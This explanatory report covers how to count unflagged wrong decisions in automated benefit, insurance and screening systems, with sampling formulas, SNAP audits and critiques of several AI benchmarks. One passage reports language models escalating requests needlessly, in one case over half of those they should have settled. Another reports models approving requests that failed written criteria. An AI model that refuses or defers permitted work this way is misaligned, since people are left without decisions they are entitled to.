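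How often people appeal also varies by insurer. KFF found that in 2024 people appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. The rules for appeals may also affect the outcome. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to reverse refusals earlier. Privately managed Medicaid plans and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. In 2025, the Medicaid plans reversed 47% of appealed refusals and the marketplace plans reversed 43%.

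HHS OIG's sample from 2019 makes it possible to see how badly appeals can mislead. In the first week of June that year, 15 large insurers refused about 12,300 requests that were eligible for the study. HHS OIG estimated from a random sample that 13% of these refusals, or 1,631, met Medicare's coverage rules. Someone with only the appeals data for 2019 could have reached two very different answers:

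| Method | Share of refusals that seem wrong |
|---|---|
| Assume all refusals are like the appealed ones | over 80% |
| Count only the refusals that insurers reversed on appeal | about 6% |
| Re-decide a random sample | 13% |

The comparison is approximate, because the appeals data cover all insurers and the whole year. Still, the first method gives at least six times the sampled rate, and the second gives about half of it. Less than a quarter of the wrong refusals, or 3% of all refusals, were reversed within three months.

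An operator should still read appeals for clues to new faults, but they can't supply the count.

### Sampling the unflagged cases

The agency needs a complete list of the unflagged determinations that took effect during the month, including approvals, and software should pick cases from it at random. If staff pick files that seem typical or interesting, nobody can calculate how far the result may be from the truth.

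An agency will get the wrong denominator if its list contains test cases or resubmissions. HHS OIG also sampled 250 refused payment claims and found that 67 were not real refusals. Some were duplicates, and others were bills that doctors had sent only for the record. Excluding them reduced the estimated number of refusals in the week from about 270,000 to 160,000.

Suppose the hypothetical agency draws 500 of its 8,500 unflagged cases, and the reference decisions show that 9 are wrong. The estimated error rate among unflagged cases is 9/500 = 1.8%, which projects to 153 silent errors a month. Another sample of 500 might easily have contained 6 errors or 13, so the agency also needs a range. The Wilson interval suits small rates:

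(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.018), n is the sample size (500) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 1.0% to 3.4%, or roughly 80 to 290 silent errors a month. If the agency drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], which here yields 0.6% to 3.0%. It performs badly when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the agency's system may still make errors.

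This range makes the other rates uncertain too. The silent error rate across all 10,000 cases is between about 0.8% and 2.9%. Reviewers found 450 errors among the flagged cases, so roughly 15% to 39% of all errors go unflagged. This treats the 450 as exact, although it too depends on how well reviewers judge the flagged cases. A sample of 500 cases is too small for a supplier to state any of these rates accurately to a decimal place.

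Monthly samples of this size are too small to detect moderate changes. If the next 500 cases contained 18 errors instead of 9, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Pooling the monthly samples helps, provided the system and the caseload have stayed much the same. Over a year, 108 errors in 6,000 cases would narrow the range to between 1.5% and 2.2%, or about 130 to 180 silent errors a month.

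Random samples can also miss a fault that affects few people. Australia's unlawful cancellations averaged 36 a month. If the agency's 8,500 unflagged cases included 36 such errors, a sample of 500 would have about a one-in-nine chance of containing none of them. If the sample did contain some, reviewers would recognise them only if they knew the current law.

Each error found deserves an investigation as well as a correction for the person affected. One claim in HHS OIG's sample was for $108 of physical therapy. The insurer meant to have staff check claims from providers with several taxpayer numbers, but it had programmed the system incorrectly, so the claim never reached them. The system selected the wrong number and denied the claim. The insurer discovered the fault when HHS OIG asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

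### Sampling more heavily where harm is greatest

A wrongly stopped benefit usually does more harm than a small overpayment, but refusals and stopped payments may be a minority of the unflagged cases. If they made up 1,000 of the agency's 8,500 unflagged cases, a simple random sample of 500 would contain about 59 of them. If two of those 59 were errors, the interval for the error rate in this group would run from about 1% to 12%, which is too wide to be very useful.

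The agency can instead divide the cases into groups, or strata, and sample the more harmful kind at a higher rate. It must then weight each group by its real size:

p = Σ (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h)

N is the total number of unflagged cases. For each group h, N_h is the number of unflagged cases, n_h is the number sampled and x_h is the number of errors found. Here is an example with 250 cases from each of two groups:

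| | Unflagged cases | Sampled | Errors found | Error rate | Projected silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals and stopped payments** | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% | 40 |
| **Approvals** | 7,500 | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 120 |
| **All** | 8,500 | 500 | 14 | 1.9% (weighted) | 160 |

Without the weights, the agency would divide 14 by 500, get 2.8% and project 238 silent errors. This estimate is too high because refusals make up half the sample but less than an eighth of the cases.

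The heavier sampling narrows the range for refusals to between 2.2% and 7.2%. The price is a less precise overall figure. Its standard error is

√ Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

where p_h is the error rate in group h. This comes to about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 18% more than a simple random sample of 500 would give. Most agencies should probably accept that, since they have more reason to worry about the refusals than about the second digit of the total.

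Strata can also be used to avoid overburdening large organizations with requests for files. HHS OIG took relatively few cases from the biggest insurers for this reason. The two largest had issued 42% of the eligible refusals of prior authorization but supplied only 50 of the 247 cases, so HHS OIG weighted the cases to correct for this.

### When the sample contains no errors

A supplier may report that it checked some cases and found nothing wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

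(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the required number of cases is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To conclude that the error rate is below 1%, the agency needs about 300 cases without an error (299 by the exact formula). For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

By the same rule, if a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. A supplier that checked 50 cases and found no errors has shown only that the rate is probably below 6%. At the agency's true rate of about 1.8%, a sample of 50 would contain no errors 40% of the time. Even if a sample of 300 contained no errors, there could plausibly be as many as 85 silent errors a month among the agency's 8,500 unflagged decisions.

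The rule no longer applies if the sample contains even one error. The agency would then need about 470 cases, with no further errors, to conclude that the rate is below 1%. It should choose the sample size in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the figure looks good can get that figure by luck.

### A count of accepted claims

Masimov and colleagues used this method to find out how many wrong claims their medical pipeline had let through. The checking model's rejections worked like flags, except that they sent claims to another model for rewriting instead of to a person. A wrong claim that the checking model accepted therefore corresponds to a silent error, though it is one statement in an answer rather than a decision about somebody's case.

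They began with 300 accepted claims and had a second, stronger model judge them. It agreed with the checker on 289 and disputed 11. A physician then reviewed 100 of the claims without seeing either model's verdict: 89 chosen at random from the 289, and all 11 of the disputed ones. The physician found errors in 2 of the 89 and 3 of the 11. The weighted estimate is

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%

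with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to the 14,274 claims that the pipeline accepted over the whole experiment, this projects to 452 wrong ones, with a range of 95 to 963. The unweighted rate would have been 5%, about 1.6 times too high. (Masimov and colleagues say that it would overstate the rate "roughly threefold", which doesn't match their own figures.)

All five errors were small departures from the guidelines. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another turned a weaker recommendation into a strong one. A reviewer reading for general plausibility would probably have approved them. For a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a wrong income limit in an otherwise sensible letter.

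The estimate depends on one physician's judgement. A different judgement on just one of the 89 claims would have changed the rate by about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 155 claims in the projection. The claims also came from 160 questions that the pipeline answered repeatedly under different settings, and the wrong heart-rate threshold appeared twice. Repeated errors provide less information than independent ones, so the interval is probably too narrow.

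### Quality control in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has an established system for counting errors this way. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households receiving benefits. As Chohlas-Wood describes, state auditors re-examine each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. They then work out what the household should have received. A payment counts as an error if it differs from that amount by more than a set tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024).

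The auditors also record where in the case each error occurred and what caused it. For example, the location might be "wages and salaries" and the cause a data entry mistake. An operator who keeps similar records can tell which step of the pipeline to repair.

States review about 50,000 cases a year in total, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews roughly half of these again, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. The second review matters more now that states have a strong reason to find few errors. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 law will require states with an error rate of 6% or more to pay part of the cost of benefits. States must also correct the errors they find by paying households what they are owed or recovering overpayments.

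USDA (2026) announced in June that the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, down from 10.93% the year before. This is a share of money, not of cases. USDA adds overpayments and underpayments and divides the sum by the total benefits issued, so a $100 overpayment to one household doesn't cancel out a $100 underpayment to another.

In its 2025 announcement, USDA (2025) said that the rate was not a measure of fraud. The Trump administration nonetheless describes the errors as fraud, waste and abuse, which anti-hunger advocates call misleading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. Feeding America (2026), a charity that supports food banks, attributes the rate to unintentional mistakes by state agencies with outdated technology and too few staff. This explanation is incomplete because auditors also find errors that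 arose when a household failed to report income.

For the same reason, the rate can't serve as an error rate for software. It combines a caseworker's typing mistakes, housing costs that the agency ignored and wages from a job that nobody mentioned. It also doesn't separate cases that somebody checked before payment from cases that nobody checked. The closest figure for the hypothetical agency is the 2.4% of cases in which a wrong decision takes effect after review, although the rate here isn't a share of cases. To get a silent error rate from reviews like these, an agency would have to record whether the system flagged each sampled case and which step caused any error.

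The rate also covers only households that receive benefits. The sample leaves out anyone the state wrongly refused, as Michigan did when it denied Marie Noon Medicaid. An agency that copies the SNAP model should therefore draw a second sample from its refusals.

### When only flagged cases give feedback

Agencies learn about most of their errors by reviewing flagged cases, so it is natural for them to adjust the system to reduce the errors they see. In the hypothetical agency, reviewers find that 1,050 of the 1,500 flagged determinations are sound, and the spot check finds 9 silent errors. Each of those 9 stands for 17 among the unflagged cases, or 153 in total, so needless flags outnumber silent errors by about seven to one. Someone who compares the raw counts will think the ratio is more than a hundred to one, and may make the system flag less.

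*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Ravil Akhtyamov, October 2026) simulates a fixed rule that screens 23,000 alerts about company owners in a credit pipeline. This experiment is separate from the paper's count of silent decisions. The rule either sends an alert to an analyst or clears it, so a wrong clearance is a silent error. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the law so that fewer alerts need an analyst, and the existing rule flags too many. After every 500 alerts, an automatic search proposes changes to the rule. Analysts review all the flagged alerts but only 5% of the clearances.

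In one version, the search adopted any change that reduced the number of visible errors in the latest batch. Over 90 runs it adopted 550 changes, 309 of which increased the true number of errors. In 49 runs, the final rule cleared more than 10% of the alerts that should have gone to an analyst. The correct rule would have cleared about 2%, because of random errors built into the simulation. In the worst group of runs, the final rule cleared nearly 80% of these alerts on average. Needless flags in that group fell to 2%, the same level as with the correct rule, so a manager who watched only the flagged cases would have thought the repair had completely succeeded.

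When analysts review every flag but only 5% of clearances, they see every needless flag but only about one in 20 wrong clearances. A change can therefore cause almost 20 wrong clearances for each needless flag it removes and still look like an improvement. One proposal was to stop flagging owners who had a formal designation against their name. On past cases, it removed 287 needless flags but made 864 correct decisions wrong, mainly by clearing owners who should have been flagged. Analysts would have seen about 43 of those 864 new errors.

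The bias doesn't always do harm. When the regulator had only raised the ownership threshold for a flag, fewer flags were the correct result, and the search usually found a good rule. The bias did harm when the search could also cut needless flags by dropping a category that still mattered.

In another version, each change was tested on past cases with known right answers. To pass, it had to reduce errors of the kind it was meant to fix and spoil no more than 0.5% of the answers that were already right. With this test, the search adopted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 90 runs ended with a rule that cleared more than 10% of the alerts that needed an analyst. But the test was too strict in half of the runs in the hardest group, where it blocked the correct repair.

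The past cases also needed new reference decisions. When Akhtyamov kept the old interpretation, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. In the main experiment, the simulation applied the new interpretation to the stored facts. This works only if someone has written that interpretation down correctly. Australia's employment department, which tested its software against outdated business rules, would have failed at this step.

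An agency that hasn't checked all its past decisions can still correct the imbalance by weighting its spot check, so that each of the 9 errors counts 17 times when it evaluates a proposed change to the flags. Akhtyamov didn't test this remedy, and the estimate is noisy because one more or one fewer error in the sample changes the monthly total by 17. The agency should therefore pool several months of spot checks before it decides to flag fewer cases.

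## Comparing systems by their silent errors

An agency can choose between two systems by counting the silent errors of each, but the comparison is fair only if both had the same chance to flag their mistakes. In the benchmark that Seck used to introduce governability, only one of the three systems could flag cases. The main result, that this system made no silent errors while the others made five and six, is therefore much weaker than it looks.

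### Seck's 11 appeals

Seck built Cognitive Core, a system that uses language models to decide institutional cases, and tested it on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals of prior authorization. Each appeal had four possible answers: overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it, or remand it (send it back because the insurer's notice was legally defective). Seck picked the 11 from a set of 26 so that no answer dominated. If most of the refusals had been wrong, a system that overturned every refusal would have scored well.

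Cognitive Core works through a case in steps, each of which is one of nine fixed types. *Retrieve* fetches documents, *classify* sorts the case, *investigate* examines an issue and *verify* checks the case against the rules. *Deliberate* recommends a disposition and *generate* writes it up. *Challenge* looks for the strongest objection to the result, and *reflect* judges whether that objection justifies a change. *Govern* then decides how much human review the case needs. A language model chooses most of the order, but ordinary software enforces parts of it, so a challenge always follows a written determination. A typical appeal took 13 steps.

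The govern step uses several measures of confidence to assign each determination to one of four tiers. Under *auto*, the determination takes effect. Under *spot check*, it also takes effect, but 10% of these cases go to a reviewer. Under *gate*, it can't take effect until a person approves it, and *hold* is stricter than *gate*. The system writes every step to a tamper-evident log.

The two baselines, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, are named after published prompting methods. Both consisted only of prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. ReAct decided each case in a single model call, while Plan-and-Solve used one call to plan and another to carry out the plan. Both received the same case files as Cognitive Core, along with the insurer's criteria, the California rules and the clinical guidelines. Their prompts included a statement that all four answers were equally valid and an instruction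 to look for a defective notice first.

Seck reports that Cognitive Core was right in 91% of cases, ReAct in 55% and Plan-and-Solve in 45%, with 0, 5 and 6 silent errors respectively. These are the individual results, with wrong answers in bold:

| Case | Right answer | Cognitive Core | Review tier | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A001, B004, G005 | Overturn | Overturn | Spot check | Overturn | Overturn |
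| C004 | Uphold | Uphold | Spot check | **Overturn** | **Overturn** |
| G004 | Uphold | Uphold | Hold | **Remand** | **Overturn** |
| D001 | Remand | Remand | Gate | Remand | Remand |
| D003 | Remand | Remand | Gate | Remand | **Partial** |
| B001 | Partial | **Overturn** | Gate | **Overturn** | **Overturn** |
| E001 | Partial | Partial | Gate | **Overturn** | **Overturn** |
| C003 | Remand | Remand | Gate | **Overturn** | **Overturn** |
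| G003 | Uphold | **Remand** | Gate | **Overturn** | **Overturn** |

The individual results don't add up to the reported totals:

| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, as reported** | 10 (91%) | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |
| **Correct, recounted** | 9 (82%) | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |
| **Silent errors, as reported** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Silent errors, recounted** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

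For the baselines, the difference is case C003, which the results table marks wrong for both but Seck's written lists of their errors omit. For Cognitive Core, the text discusses two errors, B001 and G003, but a score of 10 out of 11 allows only one. The paper is also inconsistent about the review tiers. Seck writes that five cases went to spot check, including G004, but the results table and a separate table of running times both put G004 on hold, which leaves four in spot check. The recounted figures are the ones to use unless a later version of the paper corrects the table.

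### A lean towards overturning

Only three of the 11 refusals should have been overturned in full, but ReAct overturned eight and Plan-and-Solve nine. Neither baseline upheld any. In case C004, the insurer had applied its criteria correctly, because the patient had tried one drug for too short a time. ReAct found that the criteria weren't met but still overturned the refusal. Plan-and-Solve reached the same correct finding in about 19,000 characters of analysis and also overturned the refusal.

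Seck calls this an approval prior and thinks it acts when the model commits to an answer, so more reasoning beforehand doesn't help. This is plausible, but it rests on one older model and a handful of cases. The tendency differs between models. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, gave several models 130 requests, such as insurance claims and refunds, each lacking one item required by the written criteria. When the customer's note added nothing relevant, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its reasoning switched off still approved 14.4% of them. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none, but it had an advantage because its own judgements had helped to select the cases.

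### What the zero is worth

Seck instructed the baselines to return one of four dispositions, none of which sent the case to a person. (A remand goes back to the insurer, so it isn't a flag.) Every error the baselines made was therefore silent, and their silent error count equals their total error count.

Seck defends the baselines as what a competent team would deploy if it had no specialised framework. That may be true of how the baselines reason, but a team that cared about silent errors could add one line to the prompt asking the model to flag doubtful cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash can use such an option. Sheshanarayana and Magar's *DiscernBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,400 requests based on incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. The models could cooperate, refuse or escalate. With a single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 73% of the time and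 escalated only 7% of the requests it should have settled itself. Nobody knows how many of its 13 errors in Seck's benchmark it would have flagged.

Cognitive Core, meanwhile, sent 7 of its 11 cases to gate or hold, so a person had to see 64% of them. With that much review, luck alone would often be enough. If someone had picked 7 of the 11 cases out of a hat, the chance that both errors were among them would have been

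7/11 × 6/10 = 21/55 ≈ 38%.

Random flags also help to separate the possible causes of the result:

| System | Expected silent errors in 11 cases |
|---|---|
| ReAct with no flags | 6 |
| ReAct with 7 cases flagged at random | 2.2 |
| Cognitive Core with 7 cases flagged at random | 0.7 |
| Cognitive Core with its own flags | 0 |

Most of the drop from six silent errors to zero comes from letting a person see seven cases, and some comes from Cognitive Core's better accuracy. Less than one error is due to how well it chooses which cases to flag, which is what governability is supposed to measure. Putting accuracy before flagging in the table would change the first two shares but not the third.

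Four unflagged cases are also far too few to establish a low error rate. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.53, so four correct determinations in a row are compatible with a system that gets up to about 53% of its unflagged cases wrong. (The rule of three would give 75%, because it is only accurate for larger samples.)

The systems also differed in other ways. Cognitive Core took between five and eight minutes on each of the four appeals for which Seck gives times, while neither baseline ever took more than 83 seconds. Cognitive Core's standard configuration also assigns some steps to a "higher-capability model". If that model was stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, part of the accuracy gap comes from the model rather than from typed steps.

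Seck acknowledges several of these limits. He presents the benchmark as initial evidence for a property of the architecture, not a general ranking, and accepts that 11 cases in one field are too few for statistical confidence in the accuracy figures. Seck also designed the cases to expose the failures that Cognitive Core was built to prevent. But he goes too far in treating the zero as a structural result that the small sample does establish.

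The benchmark does show the mechanism flagging two real errors. In B001, a patient wanted surgery at two levels of the neck, only one of which met the criteria. Cognitive Core first gave the right answer, a partial overturn. After its challenge step disputed that answer, a second deliberation changed it to a full overturn, which was also challenged. When both answers had failed the challenge step, the govern step sent the case to a person. The first challenge led the system to replace a correct answer, but the second gave a good reason to doubt the new one. In G003, the challenge step produced a warning that the system might be giving too much weight to a neurologist's urgent language, and the case went to a person with that warning attached. In both cases, a reviewer would have had something specific to look at, which is more than a random flag provides.

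### Giving every system the same chance

A fair comparison uses the same cases and reference decisions for every system, preferably cases that no developer has used to build or tune a system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *READY or Not*. They ran 16 language-model systems on the same 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave its confidence as a percentage, and results with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

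Every system also needs a way to flag cases. If a supplier's product has none, the agency can ask for a confidence score or add a simple rule, such as flagging every case with a missing document. A system that still can't flag anything can take part, but its result should carry the label "no flags", and another system's lead over it doesn't prove that the other system flags well.

Systems should be compared at the same review budget, meaning the number of cases that people look at. Otherwise a system can lower its silent error rate just by flagging more cases. This happened when Sheshanarayana and Magar split the decision among several copies of the same model. One copy looked for policy violations, another for hidden harm and a third for the need for oversight, and a final copy then chose an answer. Averaged over the eight models, needless escalation rose from 3.8% to 28.3%. For Gemini 2.5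 Flash it rose from 7% to 56%. Someone who looked only at the requests Gemini cooperated with would have seen an improvement, because it was right on 96% of them instead of 92%, but its overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

Alternatively, an evaluator can fix the quality of the final result and compare how much review each system needs to reach it. Chatrath and colleagues do this with the formula

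R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

where R is the share of all cases that end up right, c is coverage, a is the share of unreviewed cases that are right, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. For the hypothetical agency, this is 0.85 × 0.982 + 0.15 × 0.94 = 0.976, which matches the 2.4% of wrong decisions that take effect. The 0.94 is higher than the agency's 80% catch rate because most flagged cases were right to begin with.

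In the clinical audits, systems using GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, the GPT-5.4 system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the Sonnet 5 system 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a month, the GPT-5.4 system would need 960 more reviews. A target of 76% would be too low for stopping people's benefits, but the example shows that accuracy scores are a poor guide to how many staff an agency will need.

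The review figures also depend on an assumption, because no clinician reviewed the flagged cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, whichever system had flagged them. They acknowledge that the true figure may vary, since a selective system sends people the harder cases.

Equal review budgets can be hard to set. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values in the whole experiment, so moving its threshold by one step could send many more cases to review. An evaluator can fill the budget exactly by choosing at random among cases with the same score.

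Finally, the comparison should include flagging the same number of cases at random. The expected result can be calculated without an experiment. If a system makes E errors in N cases and people review k cases chosen at random, E × (1 − k/N) silent errors will remain on average. If the system's own flags do no better than this, its customer could get results at least as good for less money by reviewing a random sample.

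### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Comparing systems at one review budget isn't enough, because a system that does well when people review 15% of cases may do badly when they review 5%. A *risk-coverage curve* shows the error rate at every budget. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the decisions from most to least confident and accepts them in that order, plotting the share accepted (coverage) on the horizontal axis and the error rate among the accepted decisions on the vertical axis.

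Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, provides a real example. The model reads a report of a clinical trial and answers whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. It answered 1,218 questions:

| Coverage | Answers accepted | Errors among them | Error rate among them | Errors expected with random flags |
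|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% | 89 |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% | 71 |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% | 31 |

The right-hand end of the curve, at 100% coverage, shows the ordinary error rate, with no cases flagged. Moving left means flagging more cases, starting with the least confident. Random flags would produce a flat line at 7.3%, because removing cases at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest. The further a curve drops below that line, the better the confidence scores pick out errors. In this example, a person reviewing the least confident 20% of answers would see 64 of the 89 errors, compared with about 18 in a random 20%. With a perfect ranking, all 89 would be in the least confident 7.3%.

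The left-hand end of a curve is less reliable because it rests on fewer cases. By the rule of three, no errors in 427 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, and somewhat more here because several questions can concern the same trial. A threshold chosen because the curve touches zero there will also tend to do worse on new cases, so the agency should choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on another, as in the clinical audits.

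The vertical axis can mislead someone who wants the silent error rate. At 80% coverage, 2.6% of the accepted answers are wrong, but the 25 errors are only 2.1% of all 1,218 questions. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting three figures for every method: the share of cases automated, the accuracy among those, and wrong automated actions as a share of all cases. One method, a confidence threshold, had a wrong-action rate of 14.5% on one dataset and 14.2% on another. It automated 97% of cases on the first and got 15% of those wrong, but on the second it automated only 43% and got 33% of those wrong. Someone shown only the wrong-action rate would think the method had worked equally well on both.

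Researchers often reduce the whole curve to one number, the area under it, where lower is better. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Suppose there are n decisions, sorted by confidence, and the error is at position i. It adds

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

to the area. With 1,000 decisions, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues propose plotting silent errors as a share of all cases instead. The same error then adds (n − i + 1)/n², so the one in first place counts only twice as much as the one in the middle. That is also how many of the possible thresholds would let each error through. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, changing the measure altered the rankings on five of them.

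Even the better area is an average over all possible review budgets, including ones the agency could never have the capacity for. An agency that can review 15% of its cases should read each curve at 85% coverage. A system like Cognitive Core, which has fixed tiers instead of a score, gives a single point. An evaluator can compare that point with another system's curve at the same coverage.

A low curve doesn't guarantee good final decisions, because the flagged cases may be hard for the reviewer too. Li also tried sending doubtful answers to a larger general model, Gemma 4 31B, instead of a person. Replacing the least confident half of the answers reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 87.7%, whereas replacing a random half would have reduced it only to 90.1%. The larger model was right on 88% of all questions but on no more than 80% of those flagged for low confidence. An agency should therefore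 compare systems by both their silent errors and the wrong decisions that remain after review.

### Testing whether the difference is real

McNemar's test compares two systems that decide the same cases. It uses only the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't help to tell the systems apart. If the systems were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. When all b of them favour the same system, the two-sided probability of a result that lopsided is 2 × (1/2)ᵇ.

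Cognitive Core was right and ReAct wrong in four of Seck's cases, and the reverse never happened. If the two systems were equally accurate, the probability that all four cases would favour the same system is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. Against Plan-and-Solve, all five such cases favoured Cognitive Core, which gives about 6%. Neither difference in accuracy is significant at the usual 5% level. The differences in silent errors are significant, at six to nil against ReAct and seven to nil against Plan-and-Solve, but we can't tell from the test whether they come from better flags or from the baselines having no flags at all.

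Pairing becomes more valuable with larger samples. Suppose two systems decide the same 1,000 cases with the same review budget, and one leaves 15 silent errors and the other 30. If they share 10 of those errors, the first system has 5 that the second doesn't, and the second has 20 that the first doesn't. If both systems were equally prone to silent errors, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.4%. If they share none, the split is 15 to 30 and the probability is about 4%. The two totals don't show how many errors the systems share, so a supplier should provide the results case by case.

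Many comparisons will be inconclusive, and evaluators should report them that way. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how large an improvement would justify preferring one system. If the available tasks can't show whether the improvement is that large, the comparison stays "unresolved". An agency can then collect more cases or choose on cost, either of which is better than treating the higher score as the winner.

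### Separating errors by harm

A total also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose system A leaves 100 silent errors a month, of which 80 are wrongly stopped benefits and 20 are overpayments. System B leaves 150, of which 20 are wrongly stopped benefits and 130 are overpayments. If a wrongly stopped benefit is w times as bad as an overpayment, A's harm is 80w + 20 and B's is 20w + 130. B does less harm when w is above about 1.8. Most people would probably put w much higher, which would make B the better system even though it leaves 50% more silent errors.

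In Seck's benchmark, five of ReAct's six errors and six of Plan-and-Solve's seven were too favourable to the patient. Seck regards these as the most serious kind, because the insurer would immediately authorise a procedure that didn't meet the clinical criteria. Unnecessary surgery can hurt a patient. But the baselines never upheld a wrong refusal, which is the error that keeps people from treatment they are entitled to, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how the systems compare on it.

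The choice of cases to review can change the kind of harm that remains without much changing the number of errors. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which 20% of items to review. One puts the answers most likely to be wrong first, and the other ranks answers by the expected value of reviewing them. Exposure to wrong answers was almost the same, at 0.605 and 0.600. The paper's other three measures of what remained differed by 0.12 to 0.17, with two favouring the second ranking and one favouring the first. An evaluator who wants to account for harm has to decide which harms matter before looking at the results.

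### Deciding without evidence

The simulated credit pipeline in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* had a silent-decision rate of 55.1%, meaning it decided that share of the cases it should have escalated for lack of evidence. A second version, with an added layer that looks for errors and repairs them, had a rate of 6.5%. Across 3,582 such cases, unsupported decisions fell from about 1,970 to about 230.

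The comparison follows some of the rules. Both versions were tested on the same cases, and across five runs with different random numbers the rates stayed between 54.3% and 56.1% for the first version and between 6.5% and 7.4% for the second. The paper also reports errors on the other 19,418 cases, where the evidence was complete. Wrongly flagged owners fell from 22.5% to 5.0% in those cases and wrongly cleared ones from 15.3% to 3.5%, so the second version didn't improve simply by becoming stricter or more lenient overall.

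The simulation assumes that the repair layer detects each error with a probability of 0.85 and corrects a detected error with a probability of 0.92. Together, these probabilities remove 78% of errors, so the 77% to 78% fall in both rates for cases with complete evidence simply reflects the assumptions. The silent-decision rate fell by 88%, more than the two probabilities alone would produce, so another part of the simulation must also contribute. The paper acknowledges that the run shows where the failure occurs, not how well any real repair layer would work. The narrow range across runs doesn't show that either, because repeating a simulation can't test its assumptions.

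The results also leave out how many of the 19,418 decidable cases each version escalated. Without that number, nobody can compare how much review each version needs or work out what random escalation would have achieved. A buyer who hears that a product cuts silent decisions from 55% to 6.5% should ask how many cases were escalated in total before and after, and whether a real component made the repairs.

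### Screening funding proposals

The other study, *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026), uses real cases. It compares two automatic screening methods with a selection committee's decisions on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. The committee had chosen 323 of them for the next stage. One method used a language model, and the other looked for keywords that staff had drawn up for the programme. Human experts would review the proposals that a method passes on, but nobody would consider the ones it excludes any further, so a wrongful exclusion is a silent error.

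| | Language model | Keyword classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed on to people** | 244 | 370 |
| **Excluded** | 715 | 589 |
| **Wrongly excluded** | 175 | 68 |
| **Share of exclusions that were wrong** | 24% | 12% |
| **Wrong exclusions expected at random** | 241 | 198 |

The language model would have excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. Both methods beat random selection, but the keyword classifier forwarded 126 more proposals for review than the language model did, which must account for some of its advantage.

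The published counts are enough to estimate how much of the gap in wrongful exclusions arises because the language model forwarded fewer proposals than the keyword classifier. Suppose the language model had also forwarded 370 proposals, with the extra 126 picked at random from those it had excluded. The committee would have wanted about 31 of them, which would leave 144 wrongful exclusions, still more than twice the keyword classifier's 68. To match the keyword classifier, 107 of the extra 126 (85%) would have to be proposals the committee wanted, but only 61% of the language model's first 244 were. If the keyword classifier instead dropped 126 of its 370 proposals at random, it would wrongly exclude about 155, still fewer than the language model's 175.

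Nagarajappa and colleagues don't give the paired results for the 323 wanted proposals, but the totals are enough here. The comparison is least favourable to the keyword classifier if the two methods never wrongly excluded the same proposal. Even then, the disagreements would split 175 to 68, which is far too uneven to be due to chance.

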